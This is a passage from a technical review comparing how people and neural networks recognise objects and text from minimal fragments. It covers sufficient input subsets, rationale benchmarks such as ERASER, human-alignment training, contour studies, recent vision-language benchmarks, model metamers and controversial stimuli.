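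The 2018 experiment provides some evidence for this explanation. When the researchers gave 150 shortened SNLI sentences to a model of a different design, it gave the same answer as the first model 81% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from random guessing. By contrast, networks recognised only about a quarter of the scattered-pixel fragments selected by another network. The shortened SNLI sentences therefore seem to contain a cue that different models learn from the same data, but that people who have never studied the collection have no reason to know.

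The retraining aimed to make the models less confident on meaningless text. It maximised

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum rewards correct answers on ordinary examples. In the second, x̃ is a shortened example and H is entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its confidence evenly over the possible answers. The constant λ sets the balance between the two sums.

Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed, but the search now left 5.0 words on SQuAD, 2.2 on SNLI and 2.9 on VQA. Training on randomly shortened examples did not have this effect. People's scores rose everywhere except in the "neither" class. Some of the improvement must come from having more words, especially on SQuAD, where the number of words left had more than doubled. Length does not explain all of it, because on SQuAD people now preferred the model's words to an equally long random selection 63% of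 the time, up from 54%. This preference did not change on VQA.

### Sufficient words in beer reviews

Carter and colleagues applied SIS to an LSTM, a network that processes words in order. The network had learned to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how highly a reviewer rated a beer's aroma. With a threshold of 0.85, the typical sufficient set contained 3.9% of the review's words.

Many of these sets still make sense. "Smell amazing wonderful" was enough for the network and would probably be enough for most people, although the researchers did not test this. Words of praise keep much of their meaning on their own, whereas a question depends on how its words fit together. A convolutional network trained on the same reviews was about as accurate, but often relied on general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice". A person could tell from "delicious" that the reviewer liked the beer, but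 not that it smelled good. Words that were enough for one network were usually not enough for the other.

For some reviews, people had marked the sentences that described the aroma. To test whether these sentences sufficed for the LSTM, Carter and colleagues calculated

QHS = f(x_S) − f(x)

where S is the marked text and QHS stands for the quality of the human selection. A value near zero means that the marked sentences alone give about the same score as the whole review. In one review, the network's score was 0.900 for the full text and 0.903 for the marked sentences. In another, which praised a brown ale's honey and hazelnut aromas, it fell from 0.928 to 0.624, well below the threshold.

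The researchers then compared QHS with how closely the network's sufficient words matched the marked sentences. The similarity measure appears to be the share of sufficient words that lie inside the marked sentences, since the paper labels the equivalent charts for appearance and palate that way. If three of four sufficient words are inside them, the similarity is 0.75. Across reviews with a positive aroma score, the correlation between similarity and QHS was 0.49.

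The correlation of 0.49 means that marked sentences tended to preserve the network's score better when they contained more of its sufficient words, not that people and the network agreed on half of the words. Similarity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in QHS (0.49² ≈ 0.24).

Some correlation is almost inevitable. If the marked sentences contain all the words in a sufficient set, they will usually be sufficient too, although extra words can lower the score. Longer sets of marked sentences also tend to contain more of the sufficient words and keep more of the review. Comparing the marked sentences with random sentences of the same total length would show how much of the correlation depends on which sentences people chose.

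### Marked reasons and sufficient words

People who mark reasons have already read the whole text. Someone might mark "it blew me away" as praise for a beer's aroma because the previous sentence showed that "it" meant the aroma. A new reader who saw only the marked words would not know that. People may also mark five sentences that praise the aroma when one would be enough. Marked words can therefore be too few or too many to serve as the text equivalent of a minimal image.

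Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) found that models, too, cannot always predict the label from the marked reasons alone.

*Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) reports a more direct test. People saw only the words a model had selected as reasons for its label, and had to predict that label. When the selection was 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for randomly chosen words. With longer selections, the model's words became clearly more useful than random ones, and people's accuracy levelled off at around 40% of the text. The model's selections therefore included words that helped people, but the shortest ones left out context people needed.

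### Scoring the reasons

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven collections of text in which people had marked the evidence for an answer. People do not fully agree on what to mark. Their agreement was 0.62 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, and 0.71 on film reviews, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The benchmark also measures how much a model relies on a set of words r. If m(x)_j is the model's confidence in its original answer j, then

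comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x∖r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

where x∖r is the text without the words in r. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.90 on a full review, 0.40 without the selected words and 0.85 on those words alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. Despite its name, a lower sufficiency score is better, because it means that the model loses less confidence when it has only r. If r is the text that people marked, sufficiency is simply QHS with the sign reversed. Comprehensiveness can be low even for a sufficient set, if other words in the text also suffice.

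DeYoung and colleagues tested several ways of ranking words by importance. One used attention, the weights a network gives to words when it combines them, and another used LIME. They averaged each score over selections ranging from the top 1% to the top 50% of words. In the table, agreement would be 1 if every word that people marked ranked above every unmarked word.

| Text | Ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
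|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| BoolQ | Attention | 0.525 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 0.073 | 0.028 | −0.154 |
| BoolQ | Random | 0.074 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

On film reviews, attention matched the passages people marked better than LIME did, but removing LIME's top-ranked words lowered the model's confidence more. The contrast is sharper on BoolQ, where attention matched people's passages far better than chance, yet removing its top words made almost no difference to the model's confidence. A highlighted passage can therefore match the one people marked even if the model hardly depends on it. The BoolQ result needs some caution, because that model was poor at the task and removing the top words hardly lowered its confidence under any of the rankings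 tested.

These scores can also be inflated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an added procedure that detects whether a model has received a whole text or one with words erased, and adjusts the model's output to raise the score. On a collection of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's task score stayed at 58.2. Showing the selected words to new readers would reveal the inflation, because the procedure doesn't make the words more informative to people.

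## Whether training, design or scale reduces the mismatch

The clearest success so far is in text. After Feng and colleagues' retraining, people answered the shortened questions more accurately, partly because more words remained. In work on images, researchers have made networks' fragments larger or moved the networks' importance maps closer to people's, but they have mostly not shown the new fragments to people.

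The most obvious remedy is to train models on crops. Ullman and colleagues tried a version of this in 2016, and their models became much better at recognising human minimal images but still did not fail on the same images as people.

### Ensembles and dropped pixels

Carter and colleagues tried two remedies for overinterpretation, the reliance on pixels that mean nothing to people. One was ensembling, in which they averaged the scores of five separately trained networks. An ensemble of ResNet18s classified 96.1% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95.2% for a single network, and its sufficient fragments were larger than those of its members.

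The other was input dropout, which sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero in every image, during both training and testing. This also enlarged the fragments. The networks became slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs but more accurate on photographs with noise, blur or other damage:

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Same, with dropout | Damaged photographs | Same, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
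| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 91.0% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.2% | 75.1% | 80.4% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 91.1% | 74.1% | 80.4% |

The ensemble of ResNet18s gained less on the damaged photographs, reaching 77.0%.

Carter and colleagues count larger fragments as an improvement because people's accuracy rose with the share of visible pixels (R² = 0.94). But the volunteers saw only pixels selected with single networks, and none from an ensemble or a network trained with dropout. People would probably do better with more pixels however a program chose them.

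An ensemble's fragments can grow for reasons unrelated to meaning. With two categories, a confidence of 0.99 requires average log-odds of about 4.6. Suppose a fragment gives one network log-odds of 7, a confidence of 0.999, while the other four stay at 0. The average is then 1.4, which gives the ensemble a confidence of only 0.80. The search has to keep pixels that raise the other networks' log-odds, and the result could be several meaningless scatters of pixels side by side. Dropout could have a similar effect if it stays on during the search, because a fragment of 50 pixels would lose about ten of them on each run and would need extra pixels to compensate.

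Uncalibrated confidence also makes fragment sizes hard to compare between networks. Carter and colleagues therefore do not compare sizes between their single networks when they relate size to accuracy. The same problem applies to comparing an ensemble with its members.

Ensembling could still reduce the mismatch. A cue that all five networks share takes fewer pixels than five separate cues, so the search tends somewhat to favour shared ones. An experimenter could test this by showing people equal numbers of pixels selected with a single network and with an ensemble. If people recognised more of the ensemble's selections, the number of pixels could not explain the difference.

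### Training against adversarial changes

Training a network to resist adversarial changes may not stop it from relying on cues that people cannot see. These changes are tiny alterations to an image, usually invisible to people, that an attacker calculates to make a network give a wrong answer. Carter and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 network trained on images altered in this way and found that it, too, gave confident labels to a few apparently meaningless pixels. Their evidence consists of examples, and the volunteers did not see this network's fragments.

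*Semantic Apertures* (Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou, 2026) reports a related comparison using 600 photographs turned into black shapes on grey, which kept parts of an object's rim, its dark regions and its inner edges. A standard ResNet-50 correctly identified 32.2% of these shapes, and an adversarially trained one identified 12.4%. The adversarially trained network was also less accurate on the original photographs, at 81.3% against 91.0%, but that difference is much too small to explain the gap on the shapes. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs with altered textures, a method meant to encourage the use of shape, identified 21.3%.

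These are single networks that may differ in other ways, so the figures do not show what adversarial training does in general. But they give a reason to doubt that resisting invisible changes is enough to make a network recognise objects from sparse outlines.

### Training on the parts that people choose

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, tried to teach networks directly which parts of a picture matter to people. They used importance maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. The maps came from ClickMe, an online game in which a player uncovers parts of a photograph until a partner recognises the object. Pixels that players uncovered more often counted as more important. The partner was a neural network, so players may partly have learned what helps a network.

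The researchers calculated a gradient map for each of 84 networks, showing how much each pixel influenced the score. They correlated this map with the human map and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. The best network, DenseNet121, reached 38% on this scale. Agreement tended to be lower for more accurate networks, and ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, reached only 22%. Half of the networks did no better than a control that ignored the photograph and used the average human map, which mainly marks the centre.

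The remedy, which Fel and colleagues call the neural harmonizer, adds a term to training. In simplified form, training minimises

λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + classification error + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here g is the network's map and φ is the human map. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to scale i, so the two maps must agree in coarse outline as well as in detail. The function z rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign keeps only the above-average areas. The last term discourages large weights θ.

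For a vision transformer, agreement on new photographs rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy on ImageNet improved by about four points. However, the researchers measured agreement using gradient maps, the same kind of map that training had optimised. A gradient map shows which pixels influence the score when the whole photograph is present, not which pixels would be enough on their own. Fel and colleagues did not search for the harmonised transformer's smallest sufficient fragments, so it might still confidently label 50 scattered pixels.

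Another of their experiments comes closer to a fragment test. They asked 199 people to decide within 550 milliseconds whether a picture contained an animal. Each picture showed between 1% and 100% of its important pixels, as identified by people in a version of the game with two human players. The harmonised transformer's accuracy rose with the visible share much as people's did, while an ordinary transformer needed more of the picture. The harmonised model had not been trained for this behaviour, so the result is better evidence of a real change than the maps are.

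The study covers only one direction of the exchange test, because the network received fragments that people had chosen. The researchers also rescaled both accuracies before comparing them, so the result compares how quickly performance improved rather than how much people and the network could recognise from the same pixels.

### When a better network needs less

A network's design limits the area of a picture that can influence each of its features. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) built five networks in which this area was 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels across, for pictures 224 pixels wide. They trained separate versions on photographs of animals, on ImageNet and on hand-drawn sketches.

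They then ran a search modelled on the human one. A program cut four corner crops from each correctly classified picture, keeping 75% of the width and height, and enlarged them to full size. It then repeated the process on every crop the network still labelled correctly. After n steps, a crop covers 0.5625ⁿ of the picture, or about 6% after five steps and 0.3% after ten.

Networks whose features covered larger areas could usually classify smaller crops. The difference was greatest for sketches, which have no texture to rely on, and smallest for the animal photographs. Farahat and colleagues then attached a second network that combined the small features across the whole picture. The smallest sufficient crops shrank, and much of the difference disappeared. When the researchers scrambled the positions of the features before training the second network, the crops stayed large. Learning how parts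 fit together therefore seems to let a network classify smaller crops.

Carter and colleagues use fragment size to measure progress, taking a larger fragment as a sign that a network relies less on meaningless cues. But in the scrambling study, the networks that used the arrangement of parts, as people do, had smaller fragments. A small fragment could contain either a few arbitrary pixels or a well-chosen part of the object, and only a test with people can show which. Farahat and colleagues ran no such test, although some of their examples look promising. When they grouped the crops that sufficed for sketches of horses, they found clusters showing hair, legs and heads in profile.

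Enlarging the crops may explain part of the difference in size. After five steps, a crop is about 53 pixels wide and the program magnifies it roughly four times. A feature that spans 11 pixels of the enlarged crop therefore spans fewer than three pixels of the original, and that area may no longer contain anything the feature responded to in training.

The networks also labelled some of the smallest crops correctly without recognising them. Many animal photographs kept their correct label after ten steps, when the crop was only about 13 pixels wide. Farahat and colleagues explain that these photographs came from categories the networks usually give when they cannot identify the animal. Running the network on an empty picture would reveal some of these default answers.

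The training images mattered as well as the design. Even within ImageNet, scrambling hardly affected recognition of categories with distinctive surfaces, such as zebra and brain coral, but badly affected recognition of others, such as water tower and horse cart. Comparing the same network with people could therefore give different results for zebras and water towers.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*. They used a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. They trained one copy further on 100,000 natural photographs and another on altered versions that kept some texture and coarse form but broke up the objects. They then showed both copies discs with pieces cut out, arranged so that people see the edges of a shape that isn't drawn. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match,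 the missing edges scored 0.52 after training on the natural photographs and 0.26 after training on the altered ones.

Li and colleagues did only one training run of each kind, so they cannot rule out chance differences between runs. If the result holds up, the pictures used to train a network affect what it predicts in a gap. That could change which fragments suffice for recognition, but the study did not test recognition or people.

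Design can also change where a model's attention falls. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four captioning models on the same data and compared their attention with the eye movements of 49 people. Models that wrote captions with an LSTM reached 81% to 89% of the agreement between people, and those with a transformer reached 47% to 74%. But the LSTM models spread their attention widely and shifted it less than people did when the task changed, so their higher score gives little reason to expect more human-like fragments.

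### Broken outlines and larger training sets

The experiment with 50 people and 1,038 networks mentioned earlier gives the broadest evidence on scale. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) redrew the outlines of 48 everyday objects as separate pieces, using either short lines that followed the outline or dots, which have no direction. They varied the number of pieces from 12% to 100% of the maximum. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose from 12 categories.

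The researchers tested many of the networks with their original labels. They also gave all of them a new final step, trained on 120 other pictures broken up in the same way. The curves they fitted for people and for 528 existing networks imply roughly these accuracies:

| Pieces shown | People | Networks, original labels | Networks, new final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
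| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

Guessing would give about 8% accuracy. With the fewest pieces of the outline, people did no better than the retrained networks, but their accuracy rose much more with each added piece. Most networks evidently made poor use of the extra pieces.

The size of the training set predicted a network's accuracy well (correlation 0.81), while the type of design mattered relatively little. Only networks trained on about five billion pictures began to approach human accuracy. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, came close to human accuracy without extra training. Networks trained on more pictures also gained more from lines than from dots, as people do, which suggests they had learned to join pieces that point the same way.

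Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained small networks on broken outlines alongside ordinary photographs. This improved their recognition of broken objects but slightly worsened their recognition of colour photographs. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, most of these networks classified it by shape more often than a network trained specifically to do so. Training on fragments can change which cues a network relies on, but the researchers did not search for the smallest sufficient fragments before and after training.

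Their human data could support a closer comparison. Each person saw the same 48 objects at every level, from the fewest pieces to the most. The lowest level at which someone named an object would estimate that person's threshold for it, which the 2016 search could not measure. The published analysis compares average accuracy instead. Two observers can have the same average even if one needs few pieces for a pan and many for a shoe, and the other needs the reverse.

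### Current models on sparse pictures

Recent models have had mixed results on newer benchmarks. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models on 2,813 pictures in 12 groups. Each picture has a target that is incomplete, disguised or hidden. In results from November 2026, the models averaged 18.7%, and the best, GLM-5V-Turbo, reached 29.7%. Seven people, who each answered questions on 60 of the pictures, averaged 66.4%.

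The averages conceal large differences between the groups:

| Picture | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Animal reduced to sparse black and white patches | 71.4% | 88.2% (GLM-5V-Turbo) |
| Text with parts of the characters missing | 62.9% | 78.1% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Phrase split between characters and their shadows | 77.1% | 78.5% (Qwen3.7-Plus) |
| Mirrored text | 37.1% | 78.5% (GLM-5V-Turbo) |
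| Animal drawn with typed symbols | 68.6% | 47.4% (GPT-4o) |
| Word hidden in a scene | 82.9% | 8.4% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Animal hidden in a scene | 80.0% | 5.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The best model beat the human average in the first four groups. Its lead on shadows is negligible. Each human figure is based on only 35 answers, so one more correct human answer would have reversed that lead.

Most of the groups disguise or hide a target without removing much evidence. The black and white animals and the incomplete text are closest to fragments, and the best models beat people on both. On hidden words and animals, models typically described the surrounding scene and missed the target. Question wording does not explain the overall gap, because three of the models scored between 18% and 30% on the same 60 questions on which people scored 67%.

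Six models even scored higher on the black and white animals than on ordinary photographs of animals. Pu and colleagues suggest that removing texture makes the shape easier to isolate. However, they tested the models on all 800 photographs but only 306 of the 800 black and white versions, having discarded those that were badly distorted or that people could not recognise. The animals in those 306 may have been easier to identify even in the original photographs. Scoring the models on the 306 matching photographs would test this explanation.

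Newer models did not always do better. GPT-4o recognised 47.4% of the animals drawn with typed symbols and GPT-5.5 recognised 0.9%, although their scores on ordinary photographs were nearly equal.

Vadaei and colleagues tested two more recent models in November 2026. In their main task, an object-shaped opening in a fogged mirror reveals part of an unrelated scene. The colours and textures in the opening are therefore misleading, and the shape is the main clue. People and models chose from the same ten names:

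| Observer | Photograph | Black shape on grey | Opening in a fogged mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8% | 79.6% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.4% | 92.4% | 79.3% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 69.9% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the human average and GPT-6 Luna fell well short of it. Neither was its company's strongest model at the time, and both ran with low reasoning settings, so these scores do not show the best that current models can do. Seven older image networks scored between 4% and 30% on the same task.

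The researchers also checked whether the shape of the opening influenced the answers. They fitted a new final layer to DINOv2, one of the older networks, and it chose the right category, out of 100, for 25% of the mirrors. When they scrambled the opening, accuracy fell to about 1%. When they substituted the shape of a different object, the network chose that object 53% of the time. These results show that the network was using the opening, and not just clues in the mirror or the scene.

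Neither benchmark tests whether people and models need the same minimal evidence. Pu and colleagues did not reduce each picture step by step until recognition failed. A search for the minimal evidence could start from the three nested openings that Vadaei and colleagues made for each object. But a larger opening also reveals more of the misleading scene. Five of the seven networks scored higher with the middle size than with the largest, although the difference was clear for only one.

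### Failing on the same pictures

Accuracy alone cannot show whether people and models find the same pictures difficult. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared their errors on 80 silhouettes, using earlier answers from ten people who had chosen from 16 categories. They calculated

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often two observers are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often that would happen if their errors were unrelated. If both are right 80% of the time, c_exp is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 84% of the pictures, κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

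In results from August 2026, 34 of 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four of those were as consistent with people as people were with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest consistency. The other 30 had a median consistency of 78% of the human level. Among the 15 image encoders, which do not answer in words, MAE, a masked autoencoder like the one that Li and colleagues found to complete missing edges, had one of the two lowest scores. A model that fills in shapes plausibly therefore does not necessarily make human-like errors when recognising them.

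The estimates for individual models are uncertain because there were only 80 pictures, and Athreya and Malladi describe the best four models as equal to people, not better. The measure would also suit minimal and sub-minimal images, where it could show whether a model fails on the same crops as people. Full silhouettes are a much easier test, because a model could share people's errors on them and still identify a horse from scattered pixels that no person would recognise.

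## What a match or a mismatch shows about shared concepts

When researchers claim that a model has learned a human-like abstraction, they can mean any of three things:

- Same labels: people and the model give ordinary photographs the same names.
- Same cues: people and the model respond to the same details when they choose those names.
- Same parts and relations: people and the model both go by an object's parts and how they fit together, such as two wheels joined by a frame.

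A model can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested AlexNet and VGG-19, two early convolutional networks that classified ordinary photographs well. They filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, giving a teapot, for example, the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19's first answer matched the shape for 5 of the 40 pictures and the surface for 4. People in pilot tests readily named the shapes.

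In another experiment, Baker and colleagues disrupted the overall shape of objects but kept the local features of their outlines. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead changed the local contours and kept the overall shape, the networks no longer answered correctly, but people had no difficulty. The networks evidently used some cues from the outline, but not the arrangement that people relied on. Both networks are more than ten years old, so these results are more useful for illustrating how the claims differ than for understanding current models.

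### What each outcome bears on

Fragment experiments normally start from pictures that people and the model both label correctly. Having the same labels is therefore a condition of the test, not a finding. The results bear on cues and, less directly, on parts and relations:

| Recognition drops | Exchange test | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Alike | Succeeds | Supports the same cues; parts and relations remain open |
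| Alike | Fails | Counts against the same cues, despite the similar drop |
| Differently | Succeeds | Supports some shared cues; counts against the same parts and relations if people need a detail that the model can do without |
| Differently | Fails | Counts against the same cues, and so against the same parts and relations |

The 2016 models come closest to the third row. After training on patches, they recognised many human minimal images, but they also accepted most of the reduced versions that people could not name. An exchange can also succeed in only one direction. If a model recognises people's fragments but people cannot recognise the model's, the model may use the cues people use and other cues as well.

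No row is enough to establish whether people and the model use the same parts and relations, because even a small crop contains several possible cues. A more direct test would change one relation, such as the bend in the outline of a tie, and compare how the change affects people and the model.

### The argument from mismatch

If two observers share the concept of a bicycle, evidence that convinces one should at least suggest a bicycle to the other. Yet networks confidently label photographs from 51 scattered pixels in which people see almost nothing. On this argument, those networks have not learned the human concept. There are four objections to this argument.

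One reply is that people can apply the same concept through different cues. A sighted person may recognise a bicycle by its outline and a blind person by the feel of its handlebars, but both know what a bicycle is. Psychologists distinguish the core of a concept, which settles what counts as an instance, from its identification procedure, the signs people use to spot one. Osherson and Smith used this distinction in 1981 when they criticised the idea that a concept is just a typical example, or prototype. *Combining Prototypes* repeats the conclusion that a concept contains more than its prototype. Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, note that psychologists who treated concepts as definitions were mainly interested in the core, whereas minimal fragments mostly reveal the identification procedure.

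*Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) describes a related argument from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. People who blamed smallpox on evil spirits were wrong about its nature, but they were still thinking about smallpox. If someone can have a concept despite such a serious mistake, relying on an odd visual cue does not prove that they lack it.

This reply works only if the observer has something besides the identification procedure. People usually do. Someone who takes a few spokes for a bicycle will change their mind on seeing that the spokes belong to a cartwheel, and can explain why. A classifier that only assigns pictures one of 1,000 labels has much less that could serve as a core. The reply is stronger for a vision-language model, which can also answer questions about what bicycles are for and how they work. An experimenter could test this by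 placing a model's sufficient fragment in a picture that clearly shows something else. A model that still answered "bicycle" would be treating the cue as the whole concept.

### Knowledge that behaviour can hide

Another reply, from Firestone's (2020) *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, is that an observer may know more than its behaviour shows. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that float without support. Their poor motor control hides what they know. Firestone calls the knowledge "competence" and the behaviour "performance". To separate them, he recommends giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, and adapting the task to each.

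The reply applies to both directions of the exchange. People may fail on 51 pixels because a scatter of dots is a poor display for human eyes. A network may fail on a human minimal image because it has never processed anything so small and blurred. Baker and colleagues also describe a latency problem, in which a network might contain usable information about shape even though other cues determine its answers.

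This reply could be used to excuse every failure. To make it useful, a researcher has to name a limit and predict that removing it will shrink the difference. The difference does not always shrink, as Firestone's other example shows. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might be the reason, so researchers taught sign language to one chimpanzee. It learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

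The models of 2016 are a similar case. Training them on patches made them much better at recognizing minimal images, but did little to bring their recognition gap closer to that of people. The volunteers who saw the pixels that were sufficient for the networks had no comparable practice.

The human standard also has to be set carefully. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the bias of scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. In the two laboratory retests, new viewers recognised only 69% to 80% of the minimal images, so a model that misses a quarter of them does about as well as people.

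### Disagreement between replicates

A mismatch is also less impressive if two networks of the same design disagree in the same way, and a replicate recognised only about a quarter of the pixel remnants selected with another network. Bayes' theorem gives a rough idea of how much this matters. A failure to recognise a fragment multiplies the odds that two observers share a concept by

P(failure | shared concept) / P(failure | no shared concept)

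Suppose two replicates count as sharing a concept. The replicate failed on about 74% of the remnants, so the probability of a failure given a shared concept is about 0.74. The probability of a failure without a shared concept is at most 1, so one failure multiplies the odds of a shared concept by at least 0.74. If the chance of a shared concept was 50% beforehand, it is still at least about 43% afterwards.

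A model's failure on a human minimal image can be much stronger evidence against a shared concept than a person's failure on a model's fragment, provided that the display was fair to the model. If new human viewers fail on about 20% of human minimal images, one failure by a model could multiply the odds that it shares the concept by as little as 0.2, which would lower a 50% chance to 17%. Repeated failures strengthen the case, but if they share a cause, such as unfamiliar blur, they strengthen it less than multiplying the odds for each failure would suggest.

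The disagreement between replicates makes these pixels a poor basis for conclusions about networks in general, but it does not show that the networks have the human concept.

### Cues that people cannot see

A model may also use cues that help predict the right label but are invisible to people. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks are vulnerable to adversarial changes partly because they learn such cues. On this view, people fail to recognise a fragment because human vision is limited, and the model has made no mistake.

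Whether such a cue fits a shared concept depends on what it is a property of. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by the traces that different cameras leave in a photograph. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, and professionals tend to photograph wild animals with better cameras. The traces would predict the label very well, but they reflect the photographer's camera rather than the animal, so the network would misclassify a wolf photographed with a phone.

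Other invisible cues belong to the object itself. Some flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees can see and people cannot. A system that recognised a flower by these markings could pick out the same flowers as a botanist, even though it used different evidence. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by collecting new pictures with different cameras, backgrounds and lighting. A cue that belongs to the object should remain after most of these changes.

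### A match without a shared concept

A successful exchange is also open to doubt, because two observers can use the same cue for different reasons. For example, Funke and colleagues trained BagNet-33, which can use only small patches of an image, to tell closed outlines from open ones. It was right almost 90% of the time, although no patch was large enough to show whether a whole outline closed. The network often recognised an open outline by a loose end on a short line, because the distracting lines in its training pictures had only long segments.

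A person looking for a gap would probably find the same patch useful, so an exchange test on the original pictures could succeed, with both answering "open" to the same fragment. But the person understands that a loose end leaves a gap in the outline, while the network has learned that loose ends on short lines go with one label. When the researchers used distracting lines with shorter segments, BagNet-33 failed.

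Philosophers call a general version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. If an observer answers "horse" when shown a horse, and also when shown a cow in poor light, its internal state could stand for "horse", which makes the answers about cows mistakes, or for "horse or dimly lit cow", which makes them correct. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the problem when discussing similarities between models, and argues that similar internal structure does not prove that two models represent the same thing.

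In the minimal images test, people and a model could agree on a patch without either having identified a horse, because "cow" counted as a correct answer for the horse. An experimenter could check for this by adding closely matched crops of cows, donkeys and deer. Two observers who accept the same horses and reject the same donkeys are more likely to share a concept than two who have only agreed about horses.

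### Model metamers

Fragment tests remove parts of a picture until the answer changes. An alternative is to change the picture as much as possible while the model continues to treat it as the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, named the resulting inputs after human metamers, which are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. They made them as follows:

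1. Run a network on a natural image x and record the activity at one of its stages, f_k(x).
2. Start with random noise and adjust its pixels until the new image x′ produces almost the same activity, so that f_k(x′) ≈ f_k(x).
3. Check that the match is much closer than between random pairs of images, and that the network still gives x′ the same label.
4. Show x′ to people and ask them to choose from 16 categories.

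If the network ignores only the differences that people also ignore, people should recognise x′ as the same kind of object. They usually did when the researchers matched an early stage, where the network still keeps most of the picture. At the latest stages of ten standard vision networks, human recognition fell close to chance (about 6% with 16 categories), and many of the images looked like noise.

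Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results, and so did networks trained without labels. Training on pictures with altered textures did not help either.

Unlike a fragment, a metamer matches the network's response to the whole picture, so the finding is relevant to how the network processes complete photographs. However, a metamer that starts as noise is at least as unnatural as a masked photograph, and the search for matching activity might favour some kinds of metamer over others.

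The experiment also supports the reply about replicates. Other networks mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard network, and people's success with a set of metamers correlated strongly with other networks' success. So much of the mismatch with people came from quirks of individual networks. Feather and colleagues consider whether individual people might have similar quirks, which nobody can test directly because it would require access to responses inside a person's brain. They doubt that such quirks are inevitable, since some changes to the networks greatly reduced them.

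Adversarial training, one of those changes, made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, although people still found late-stage metamers harder to recognise than natural images. This is more encouraging than the fragment experiments, in which an adversarially trained network still gave confident labels to apparently meaningless pixels. But resistance to attack does not seem to be the reason for the improvement, because among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

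Passing the metamer test or the fragment test proves little, so both are more useful for ruling out a match in concepts than for confirming one. A program that copied its input would pass the metamer test, because its only metamer would be the original picture, but it could not recognise anything. A model that needed almost the whole photograph would pass the fragment test, because people could easily recognise such large fragments.

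### Controversial stimuli

Golan and colleagues asked which of several models comes closest to human judgement. They created images on which two models confidently disagree, so that human answers had to count against at least one of them. To make an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, a program adjusts random noise to increase

c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

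p_A(7) is model A's confidence that the image contains a 7, and the other terms are defined the same way. Because the score is a minimum, it is high only when all four conditions hold. If model A gives 0.90 to 7 and 0.10 to 3, while model B gives 0.85 to 3 and 0.20 to 7, the score is 0.80. The researchers required a score of at least 0.75.

| | Handwritten digits | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
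| Models compared | 9 | 7 |
| Controversial images per experiment | 720 | 420 |
| Natural images per experiment | 100 | 60 |
| Observers | 30 | 60, in two experiments |

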